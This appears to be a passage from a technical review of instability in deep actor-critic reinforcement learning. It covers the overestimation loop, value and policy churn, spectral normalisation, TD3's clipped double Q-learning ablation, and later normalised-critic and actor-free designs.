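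The proof assumes that the critic can represent any function exactly, and most agents escape when it can't. The actor drifted to the right in half of the runs, but only about 1% failed. A neural critic can't represent a sudden jump, so its estimates usually slope between the rewarded actions and the others, and this slope leads the actor back.

In a failed run that the researchers plotted in detail, the critic's estimate at position 0 had a local peak at the actor's action of 0.1, with a valley between that action and the rewarded ones. Action 0.1 and the actions in the valley had equal true values, so the critic slightly overrated 0.1 relative to its neighbours. This error didn't need to grow to hold the actor in place.

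The best evidence against the loop as the cause is the success of a variant called DDPG-argmax. It replaces the actor's gradient step with a search over 100 random actions and trains the actor to output the one with the highest estimate. If the failures had come from the actor seeking out overrated actions, this more thorough search should have made them worse, but DDPG-argmax quickly reached a 100% success rate. SAC, which samples its actions from a distribution, also reached 100%.

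The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. In a version of HalfCheetah that rewarded the agent only for running above a certain speed, DDPG-argmax did better than DDPG over six seeds. Matheron and colleagues then let a well-trained policy act in one of every 20 episodes, so that the buffer always contained good behaviour. DDPG improved a lot but still didn't fully solve the task. They caution that extrapolation error and overestimation may also contribute in tasks of this size.

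### Churn and its chain effect

In a deadlock both networks stop changing, but they can also harm each other when an update changes their outputs for inputs outside the batch just trained on. This change is called *value churn* when it affects the critic's estimate for a state-action pair, and *policy churn* when it affects the actor's output for a state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) cites an earlier finding that a single update of Double DQN changes the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the buffer.

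Churn, like self-excitation, depends on the neural tangent kernel. If the batch contains one transition with state $s$, action $a$ and TD error $\delta$, and the learning rate is $\eta$, the churn at another state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$ is approximately

$$c_Q(\bar s,\bar a)\approx\eta\,k_Q(\bar s,\bar a;s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$$

$$c_\pi(\bar s)\approx\eta\,k_\pi(\bar s,s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi(s)}$$

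where $k_Q$ and $k_\pi$ are the kernels of the critic and the actor. Self-excitation is a special case in which value churn raises a target by more than training raises the estimate. In general, both kinds of churn can go in either direction.

#### From one update to the next

Suppose the critic's estimates for one pendulum state are −100 for a torque of 0 and −99.9 for a torque of 1. The slope is positive, so the actor's update increases the torque. A critic update on other states then lowers the two estimates by 0.1 and 0.3, to −100.1 and −100.2. The slope is now negative, so the actor will reduce the torque the next time this state appears in a batch.

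Policy churn in turn changes the critic's targets. Suppose an actor update on other states raises the torque in this state by 0.2, and the critic's estimate there falls by 5 per unit of torque. The estimate for the actor's action drops by 1, so the target for any transition that leads to this state drops by 0.99. The critic then trains on the lower target, which causes more value churn elsewhere.

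Tang and Berseth call this cycle the *chain effect*. Updates cause churn, which shifts the critic's slopes and the values of the actor's actions, and those shifts bias the next updates. In this example the value of the actor's action fell, but a different batch could have raised it. The cycle can run without any preference for overrated actions.

"Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn" derives the bias that churn adds to a single update of each network. It also says that these biases accumulate and can amplify each other over many updates, but it doesn't prove this and leaves the long-term theory to later work.

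#### Measurements in TD3 and SAC

Tang and Berseth measured churn in TD3 and SAC agents training on MuJoCo tasks. They compared the agents' networks with versions from up to 50 updates earlier, using states and actions from a separate batch. The average size of both kinds of churn rose with the number of updates between versions and then levelled off. The researchers suspect that the slow-moving target network limits churn.

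With the sign of each change kept, value churn fluctuated around zero, which fits a disturbance with no preferred direction better than a steady rise. But the churn was measured at recorded actions, and the loop would raise estimates most at the actions the actor currently chooses.

They also used the current critic to compare the actor's current action in each state with its earlier one. The current action had the higher estimate on average, even though the states came from outside the training batch. An actor that is learning well should produce this result, but so should one that is moving towards overrated actions. The estimates came from the critic rather than from measured returns, so they can't tell these two cases apart. Tang and Berseth warn that the apparent improvement could be "delusional".

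#### Reducing the churn of the actor, the critic or both

Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the buffer and penalises a network if its outputs on that batch differ from those of its previous version. They applied it to the critic alone, to the actor alone, and to both.

Reducing the actor's churn often improved returns, most clearly on Ant, and it helped TD3 more than SAC. Reducing the critic's churn improved returns only slightly. One possible reason is that churn in the actor immediately changes how it behaves in the environment, while the target network partly shields the training targets from churn in the critic. Applying both penalties at the same strengths didn't easily combine the two gains.

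CHAIN's benefit doesn't come simply from training more slowly. A lower learning rate should also reduce churn, because smaller updates change less, but halving TD3's learning rate lowered its return from 4,059 to 2,775 on Walker2d and from 3,069 to 2,409 on Ant. At a tenth of the original rate, the return fell to 1,314 on Walker2d and 1,024 on Ant.

In an offline experiment with implicit Q-learning (IQL), where the actor can't affect the critic, reducing the churn of either the actor or the critic still improved the average score on five of six maze datasets. Churn can evidently harm a network without the chain effect, so better returns with CHAIN are weak evidence that the actor and critic amplify each other's disturbances.

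The researchers also trained the IQL critic completely, froze it, and then trained the actor. This removed all churn from the critic while the actor learned, but the average score over the six datasets fell from 57 to 41. They couldn't fully explain the result, but it shows that an actor can do better with a critic that is still changing than with a finished one.

A test that separates churn from the loop would compare the critic's estimates with returns at the actor's current actions, with and without CHAIN. If CHAIN improved performance but left the overestimation unchanged, churn would be the better explanation. If the overestimation also fell, the result would be ambiguous, because penalizing changes in the actor also slows its movement towards overrated actions. Tang and Berseth measured churn and returns but didn't make this comparison.

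#### Later work on churn

In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) connect churn to *plasticity loss*, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. In their account, the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of inputs loses rank as an agent trains on a series of changing tasks. This means that the gradients for different inputs become more alike, so an update for one input changes the outputs for many others and churn increases. They argue that more churn in turn lowers the rank further.

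A version of CHAIN raised the sum of the average scores from 55 to 102 on 16 video games, each with a sequence of five levels. An agent that restarted with new weights on every level scored 71, so reducing churn helped more than removing the effects of earlier levels.

These agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update changes the policy. PPO's actor doesn't follow the gradient of a Q-function, so it can't form the same actor-critic loop as DDPG. The experiment is therefore good evidence that churn does harm outside that loop, but it doesn't show how much of the instability in DDPG or TD3 comes from churn.

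Later papers disagree about where to intervene. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* accepts the link between churn and falling rank but changes the network instead of adding a penalty, combining a fixed path through each layer with one that learns. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes shrinking gradients to the changing mix of data in the replay buffer and proposes a new way of sampling the buffer to complement churn reduction.

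According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work suggests that preserving plasticity matters more for SAC's critic than for its actor. CHAIN, however, helped more when applied to the actor. Both findings can be true, because a critic can lose its ability to fit new targets without its predictions changing much on data outside each batch.

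### Exploding gradients through the critic

Policy churn also grew when Tang and Berseth made PPO's networks larger, and reducing the churn recovered some of the performance lost at the larger size. In DDPG and SAC, large networks can cause a further problem because the actor's gradient passes through every layer of the critic. If those layers amplify it, the actor receives a very large gradient even when the critic's estimates are right.

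Suppose the critic correctly values an action $a$ at $-c\,a^2$, so that the best action is 0. If the actor takes plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies its action by $1-0.2c$. With $c=1$, each step shrinks the action by a fifth. With $c=15$, the multiplier is −2, and an actor that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.2, then 0.4, then −0.8. The actor's actions get steadily worse because each step goes in the right direction but overshoots the best action by more than the last, even though the critic overrates none of them.

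#### Larger networks on 15 tasks

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, studied this problem in agents that learn from camera images. They trained their main agent, a version of SAC, on 15 control tasks with ten seeds each. Its actor and critic networks normally had two hidden layers. The researchers replaced these networks with deeper ones that used layer normalisation and *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Both features help very deep networks train well in other fields, but here the change often reduced performance, sometimes to almost nothing.

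On a task where the agent has to swing up a pole on a cart, the large and small critics began with similar losses, but the large critic's loss later grew much larger. This is evidence against overfitting, because a large network that had memorised a small dataset would have a lower loss on the data in the replay buffer. The gradients of the large actor and critic also grew, with big spikes, especially in the actor.

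Bjorck and colleagues argue that the cause is the actor's gradient passing through the critic. The largest *singular value* of a weight matrix, written $\|w\|$, is the most by which the matrix can stretch a difference between two inputs. For a plain critic with $N$ layers and ReLU activations,

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')|\le\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|\cdots\|w_N\|\,\|a-a'\|$$

The same product limits the slope the actor receives. If each of four layers can triple a difference, the slope can reach 81. In the pole task, the largest singular value the researchers tracked grew greatly in the large network but not in the small one.

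These agents trained with Adam, so steadily large gradients don't produce larger steps, but sudden spikes do. At the usual settings, a gradient 100 times its normal size makes the next step about 3.3 times as long, and momentum keeps the following steps long too. The spikes in the actor's gradient are therefore better evidence for this mechanism than its overall growth.

#### Spectral normalisation

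*Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so a normalised layer cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. It comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network also learns from gradients that pass through another. Bjorck and colleagues applied it to every layer of the actor and the critic except the first and last, which they left unnormalised because a critic may need to output large values.

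With spectral normalisation, the large networks learned fairly steadily on all 15 tasks, and their gradients in the pole task stayed stable. They did better than the same networks without it on every task but one, where they were narrowly behind. They also had higher average scores than the standard small network on all 15 tasks, or on 13 when compared with results supplied by the small network's original developers.

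The researchers repeated the comparison with a DDPG agent on five tasks. These are its average returns over ten seeds:

| Task | Small network | Large network | Large network with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Balance a pole (sparse reward) | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Stand on one leg | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reach a target | 756 | 77 | 802 |

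The large network failed on tasks that the small one could solve, but spectral normalisation restored or improved the large network's performance. This is strong evidence that the large network was unstable rather than unsuited to the tasks.

#### Where the instability comes from

*Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* varied the depth of the networks in its ablations, but never applied the normalisation to the critic alone or to the actor alone. Its results therefore show that smoother networks helped, but not that the gradient passing from critic to actor caused the trouble.

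The mathematical argument doesn't settle this either, because it describes plain networks, which have no skip connections. A skip connection adds a block's input back to its output, so the block can double the difference between two inputs even if its other layers don't increase it. The first and last layers were also free to grow.

Spectral normalisation could also have worked by weakening the loop. It limits the critic's slope even where that slope is wrong, so the critic's errors have less influence on the actor. A rising critic loss is also a common sign of diverging values, and the researchers didn't compare the critic's estimates with returns to check for this. Layer normalisation alone didn't prevent the failure, although it stopped values from exploding in several of the self-excitation experiments. But those experiments used plain networks, while here skip connections carried signals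 around the normalised layers.

*Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied spectral normalisation to the critic and reports that steadier critic updates helped the policy learn. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) applied it to Q-learning, where no actor takes gradients through the critic, so any benefit there cannot come from better actor gradients. It normalised only one or a few layers because the right action in a video game can depend on a few pixels, such as those showing a ball, and a very smooth critic might not respond to them.

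More recent work on large networks places less emphasis on the critic's effect on the actor. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to poorly chosen architectures combined with training targets and data that keep changing. In its experiments, stabilising the gradients made a variety of agents work well across many network sizes.

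*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined the parts of an agent separately. Layer normalisation was the most important feature for critics of standard size, but neither a better architecture nor a better training method alone was enough to make large critics work. The most stable results came from combining the two, with a training method that keeps many of the critic's connections switched off and changes which ones are active. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that recent forms of normalisation do not fully stabilise critics. These results suggest that large critics have problems regardless of the gradient they pass to the actor.

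A more direct test would leave the critic's weights alone and limit only the gradient it passes to the actor. If this stopped the actor's spikes and the critic's loss stayed low, the large gradient would be the likely cause. If the critic's loss still exploded, the problem would lie in the critic's own training or its targets. To rule out the loop, the experimenter would also have to check the critic's estimates against returns, because a smaller gradient also slows an actor moving towards overrated actions.

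## What happens when one link of the loop is cut

The loop needs three links. The actor moves towards actions the critic overrates, the critic's training targets include its estimates for those actions, and training on those targets raises the estimates further. If the loop causes a failure, weakening any one link should help. Once one change has broken the loop, weakening a second link should add little.

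But a remedy can work for reasons its designers didn't intend. Keeping the actor close to the recorded actions weakens the loop, but it also makes the agent imitate good data. One-step training removes distribution shift as well as the feedback between actor and critic. So a higher return is only weak evidence that weakening the loop caused the improvement, unless the experimenters also measured the value estimates or changed one part at a time.

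### Taking the lower of two estimates

Clipped double Q-learning, the best-known part of TD3, weakens the second link by lowering the targets. Two critics train on the same transitions with the same target,

$$y=r+\gamma\min\left(Q_1'(s',a'),\,Q_2'(s',a')\right)$$

where $a'$ is the target actor's action. The actor follows only the first critic. The target can never be higher than the first critic alone would make it, and it is lower whenever the second critic disagrees downwards.

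In the earlier example of the hanging pendulum, pushing left and pushing right were both worth −300, and each estimate was off by +10 or −10. If a single critic picks the push it rates higher and also values that push, its estimate averages −295. In double Q-learning, a second critic with independent errors values the chosen push instead, so its errors cancel and its estimate averages the correct −300. The lower of the two critics' estimates for that push averages −302.5, because it is −310 whenever the second critic underrates that push or the first critic underrates both.

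If the second critic has the same errors as the first, all three methods give −295. This explains why the Double DQN remedy hardly reduced DDPG's overestimation. The current and target networks are nearly the same, so the target still contains the error that shifted the actor's policy.

TD3's two critics start with different weights but share a replay buffer and a target. In the one-state example, both critics would have the same weight after fitting the shared label once. Taking the minimum of their estimates would then have no effect, and with the actor at 0.2 the estimates would diverge as before. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the method converges to the correct values when each critic is a table and the agent keeps trying every action. Their proof also relies on the shared target, which shrinks the gap between the tables until taking the minimum no longer matters.

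Clipping, which takes the lower of two critics' estimates, has an effect only where the critics disagree. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this by writing the lower estimate as the average of the two minus half the gap between them. For estimates of −290 and −310, that is −300 minus 10, or −310. Clipping therefore penalizes uncertainty, and it could improve an agent by making it more cautious even if overestimation wasn't the problem.

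### The 2018 ablation

Fujimoto and colleagues added each part of TD3 to their re-tuned DDPG and removed each part from the full algorithm. They also tried the two older remedies in place of clipping. The returns below are averages over the last ten evaluations of each of ten runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
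| with clipping | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| with delayed actor updates | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| with target noise | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double DQN instead of clipping | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
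| Double Q-learning instead of clipping | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

On Ant, clipping raised DDPG's return almost sevenfold, and removing it from TD3 lowered the return by 80%. The older remedies produced returns between these extremes, and those that reduced overestimation more on Hopper and Walker2d, where the researchers measured it, produced higher returns on Ant. We would expect this pattern if overestimation caused most of the damage on Ant.

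The pattern does not hold on HalfCheetah. Adding clipping to DDPG lowered the return by 23%, removing it from TD3 raised the return slightly, and the Double DQN version scored highest even though it hardly reduces overestimation. On Hopper, clipping did little for DDPG but made a large difference in TD3, so its effect also depends on the algorithm's other components.

#### Why the tasks differ

The ablation doesn't explain why Ant and HalfCheetah differed. Falls end episodes early on Hopper and Walker2d, which could make a bad action more harmful there, but the researchers classed both Ant and HalfCheetah as tasks with stable episode lengths. HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have six-dimensional actions and responded to clipping in opposite ways, so the number of joints doesn't explain the difference either.

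A more likely explanation is that the errors themselves differ. Overestimation does little harm when it is uniform across actions or encourages useful exploration. We can't check this without value estimates for Ant and HalfCheetah.

Results on other tasks support the idea that clipping helps only where overestimation dominates. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, found that clipping helped in simulated locomotion but considerably reduced returns in MetaWorld, a set of tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Overestimation was much more common in the locomotion tasks. In most of the MetaWorld tasks, successful runs underestimated values about as often as they overestimated them, so clipping, which lowers every target, had less overestimation to correct.

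#### The cost of underestimation

TD3 favors underestimation over overestimation, but underestimates can persist. An online agent avoids the actions its critic underrates, so it collects little data that would correct those errors.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics*, found that TD3 underestimated values on Walker2d. They added a second actor, took the lower of the two critics' estimates for each actor's action, and put the higher of the two results in the target. This raised the value estimates, but returns on Walker2d stayed close to TD3's. Making the targets more pessimistic didn't help either. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) varied how many SAC critics the target takes the minimum over, and no number improved on the published MuJoCo results.

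Lyu and colleagues also gave DDPG a second actor while keeping a single critic. The target used whichever actor's action the critic gave a lower value. This reduced overestimation on Walker2d, and returns across the MuJoCo tasks averaged 1.67 times DDPG's. The higher returns may not come only from reduced overestimation, because the second actor also changed how the agent behaved. At each step, it took whichever actor's action the critic gave a higher value.

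Another experiment isolated the second actor's effect on exploration by using it only to explore and leaving the critic's targets unchanged. The agent starts between two gold mines, with a reward of 1 at the nearer mine and 4 at the farther one. Over 40 runs, DDPG usually ended up at the nearer mine, while the agent with two actors reached the farther one much more often. The second actor can therefore raise returns without correcting any value estimate.

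### Slower actors and noisier targets

Delaying the actor's updates gives the critic more time to reduce its errors before the actor changes again. Target noise spreads each target over neighbouring actions, so a narrow peak in the critic's estimates raises the target less. In the ablation, neither had much effect on DDPG on its own. Removing either one from TD3 lowered the return by more than a quarter on Hopper but by at most 12% elsewhere, and TD3 did slightly better without the delay on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The delay also applies to TD3's target networks, so even its effect on Hopper may not be due to the slower actor.

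### Following the critic only near recorded actions

A slower actor can still end up at the same overrated actions. *QF3* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts where an online actor may follow the critic, which weakens the first link directly. Its actor is a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action over several small steps. Training adds noise to an action from the replay buffer and has the actor predict the final action in one step. Each component of the action, such as the torque at one joint, follows the critic's slope only if the actor's predicted change to it is within a set distance of the change that would recover the recorded action. Otherwise, the actor learns that component only by imitating the recorded action.

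Without this limit, learning collapsed on a humanoid task, even when the researchers cut the actor's learning rate to a tenth. A separate test started with an actor that could already solve a manipulation task. Without the limit, its success rate fell to nearly zero within 100,000 steps, though it later recovered. These results fit the loop well, because the critic is least reliable far from the data. The limit remained active beyond early training. After 500,000 steps on the humanoid task, it still blocked the critic's slope for 18% of the action components.

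However, the limit has a second function, because the one-step prediction of the actor's action is also accurate only near the recorded action. Without the limit, the actor may receive the critic's slope at an action it wouldn't take, which could harm learning even if the critic is accurate.

### Changing how the critic generalises

The third link depends on how far each critic update spreads to other actions. Nauman and colleagues tested whether it helps more to control this spread or to correct overestimation directly. They built 64 versions of SAC, each with at most one method from each of three groups:

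- *Value corrections:* clipping, or one of two methods that adjust the pessimism of the targets during training.
- *Network regularisation:* layer normalisation, spectral normalisation or weight decay, applied only to the critic.
- *Plasticity methods:* periodic resets of the networks' weights, a different activation function, or an optimiser designed to preserve the ability to learn.

One study trained each version of its agent with ten seeds on 14 tasks, at update-to-data (UTD) ratios of 2 and 16, and compared the critics' value estimates with the returns measured in rollouts. Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and resets reduced overestimation more than methods designed to reduce it. In agents that already had network regularisation or a plasticity method, adding a value correction often lowered the return.

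We would expect this pattern if the remedies weaken different links of one cycle. The regularised critics overestimated less even though their actors were as free as before to follow the critic's gradient. But the same regularisation should also help a critic that diverges through self-excitation while the actor is frozen, so the result shows that generalisation matters without showing that the actor had to keep moving.

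Researchers introduced resets to restore a network's ability to learn, but resets also turned out to be among the best ways to reduce overestimation. One likely reason is that a reset discards the critic's accumulated errors while keeping the data in the replay buffer.

No single method worked best on every task. Layer normalisation was essential for the simulated dogs but did poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation worked better. In a small test with camera images, layer normalisation halved the return on one task and raised it by more than half on another. Overestimation had the strongest correlation with low returns in both benchmarks, but on the dog tasks, where overestimation was most severe, the size of the critic's gradient was a better predictor.

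#### A large critic without clipping

In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues built on these findings with BRO, a version of SAC whose critic has about 5 million parameters. BRO combines layer normalisation with weight decay and resets, and its target uses the average of two critics instead of the minimum. Going back to the minimum (clipping) caused one of the largest performance losses of any change they tested.

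They also compared three critic architectures on the dog tasks, with the rest of BRO unchanged. The estimates and TD errors are averages over training:

| Critic | Final return | Value estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's layer-normalised network | 764 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectrally normalised network | 74 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

The plain network's estimates were nearly 800 times those of the spectrally normalised network, but the plain network's agent earned more than twice the return. Both agents did badly, so preventing exploding values was not enough to produce a good agent. The layer-normalised critic also fitted its targets far better, which may matter as much as its lower estimates.

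BRO also lost only a little performance on average without target networks, although the effect varied between tasks. DDPG, by contrast, had needed them on the pendulum. Target networks are apparently less necessary when the critic's updates spread less.

#### Normalised critics in 2025 and 2026

More recent designs constrain the critic more strictly. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) rescales the critic's weight vectors to length 1 after every update and does the same to the output of its hidden layers. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns and uses their probability-weighted average as its estimate. The estimate can't leave the range of that set, so it can't diverge, but it can still be too high within that range.

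With SAC at a UTD ratio of 1, this design averaged a normalised score of 0.848 over 57 tasks, compared with 0.807 for BRO. Its critic's weights and gradients also stayed steady in size throughout training, while its predecessor's fluctuated. *FlashSAC* (2026) likewise keeps the weights at a fixed length. It describes the instability of bootstrapped critic updates as worsening with larger networks and more state and action dimensions.

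These designs change too much at once to test the loop, but some narrower comparisons are more informative. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added layer normalisation separately to the actor and the critic of TD3+BC. Normalising the critic made training faster and more stable, whereas normalising only the actor worsened performance on HalfCheetah. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the critic, although normalising both networks worked best.

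*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an agent that learns only from its current policy's data, which makes its value targets more stable. Normalisation mattered less for this agent than it does for off-policy methods, as we would expect if normalisation mainly stops bootstrapped errors from spreading. But it still helped in most environments, so it must have other benefits too.

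How the critic processes the actor's actions also affects learning. Batch normalisation rescales a network's signals using averages over many inputs. During the actor's update, the critic can take these averages from the current batch or use stored ones. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that learning was stable with stored averages, while performance was much worse with averages from the current batch. The study suggests that current-batch averages can hide how far the actor's behaviour has shifted from the behaviour recorded in the buffer.

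Normalising the critic does not prevent every failure. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that layer normalisation and other forms of critic regularisation did little to improve the returns of SAC agents with very small actors. In the Walker2d comparison by Bu and colleagues, layer normalisation prevented exploding values but lowered returns.

### Removing the separate actor

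If the learned actor were the source of the trouble, an agent without one should be more stable. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, tested such an agent, called Q3C. For each state, its critic proposes a set of candidate actions, usually 20, and estimates a value for each. The estimate for any other action is a weighted average of the candidates' values:

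$$Q(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat Q_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{|a-\hat a_i|^2+c\,(\hat Q_{\max}-\hat Q_i)}$$

Here $\hat a_i$ is a candidate, $\hat Q_i$ is its value, and $c$ controls the smoothing. Suppose the candidates for the pendulum are torques of −1 and 1, with values of −300 and −280, and $c=0.05$. At a torque of 0, the weights are 0.5 and 1, so the estimate is about −286.7. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best action is always one of the candidates. The agent finds it by comparing 20 values.

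Q3C removes the actor network but keeps the loop's first link, because it still chooses the action with the highest estimate. It finds that action exactly, whereas a DDPG actor only moves towards it, so maximisation bias should be at least as strong. Q3C also keeps TD3's two critics with clipping, its target networks and its target noise, so the experiment can't show whether a method without an actor needs these safeguards.

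Over ten seeds, Q3C and TD3 had similar returns on Hopper (3,206 and 3,113) and HalfCheetah (9,469 and 9,985). TD3 did better on Walker2d (4,771 against 3,977) and on Ant (5,168 against 3,698), the task where clipping had made the largest difference in the 2018 ablation. On standard tasks, removing the actor did not generally improve returns.

Q3C did clearly better than TD3 when the researchers restricted the actions so that only those in certain regions had any effect. On the restricted HalfCheetah, it averaged 4,358 to TD3's 2,277. Korkmaz and colleagues attribute this to local optima. When the critic's estimates have many separate peaks, an actor that only climbs can get stuck on a low one. This is a real weakness of learned actors, but it differs from the problem in the loop, where the actor finds actions whose estimates are too high.

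Some familiar problems appeared even without an actor. Q3C's policy changes whenever its critic does. This made training sensitive to the learning rate, which the researchers had to reduce gradually to a tenth of its initial value. The candidates also tended to cluster at the edges of the permitted range until a penalty pushed them apart. Without the penalty, the return on HalfCheetah fell to 5,283. Yue and colleagues had also seen actions settle at the edges when critics diverged, although Q3C's candidates may cluster for a different reason. Comparing Q3C's estimates with its returns, with clipping switched off, would better test whether the loop persists without an actor.

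### Removing bootstrapping

Shah and colleagues' pump task cuts the second link completely. The agent chooses three settings for a pump controller and receives a reward. There is no next state, so the critic learns only from observed rewards and never bootstraps from its own estimates. If bootstrapping were the only source of instability, training on this task should be stable.

In more than 33,000 experiments, training was often unreliable even though the critic's errors never entered its own targets. Some runs did well while others with the same settings failed, and inaccurate critics were a major cause. Results were more consistent when the critic had 256 units per layer instead of 64, or when the observed reward replaced part of the critic's estimate in the actor's update. Evidently, a critic's errors can lead the actor to a bad policy without feeding back into the critic's training.

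The learning rates of the two networks also mattered. With a Gaussian policy and a high critic learning rate, multiplying the actor's learning rate by 10 made performance collapse. Making ten times as many actor updates at the original rate was much safer. Shah and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from large simultaneous updates to both networks, and not just from a large overall change in the actor.

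The form of the policy often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. A beta distribution, which is confined to a fixed range, best combined high reward with consistent runs. SAC's usual choice, a Gaussian squeezed into the permitted range, was among the least reliable. The effect of extra actor updates also depended on the policy's form. Going from 1 to 30 updates per step made beta policies better and more consistent, but made results with SAC's Gaussian policy about four times as variable.

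The most reliable schedule trained the critic before each actor update until the critic's error fell below a threshold or it had made 100 updates. With ten actor updates per step, Gaussian policies were 11 times as variable under a fixed schedule of one critic update as under this adaptive schedule. This supports the reasoning behind TD3's delayed actor updates, although TD3 waits for a fixed number of critic updates and doesn't check the critic's error.

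The threshold is harder to apply in ordinary reinforcement learning than in the pump task, where the critic's loss measures how far its predictions are from real rewards. A critic trained by bootstrapping can have zero loss and still be badly wrong, as in the one-state example, so a threshold on the loss might let the actor learn from an inaccurate critic.
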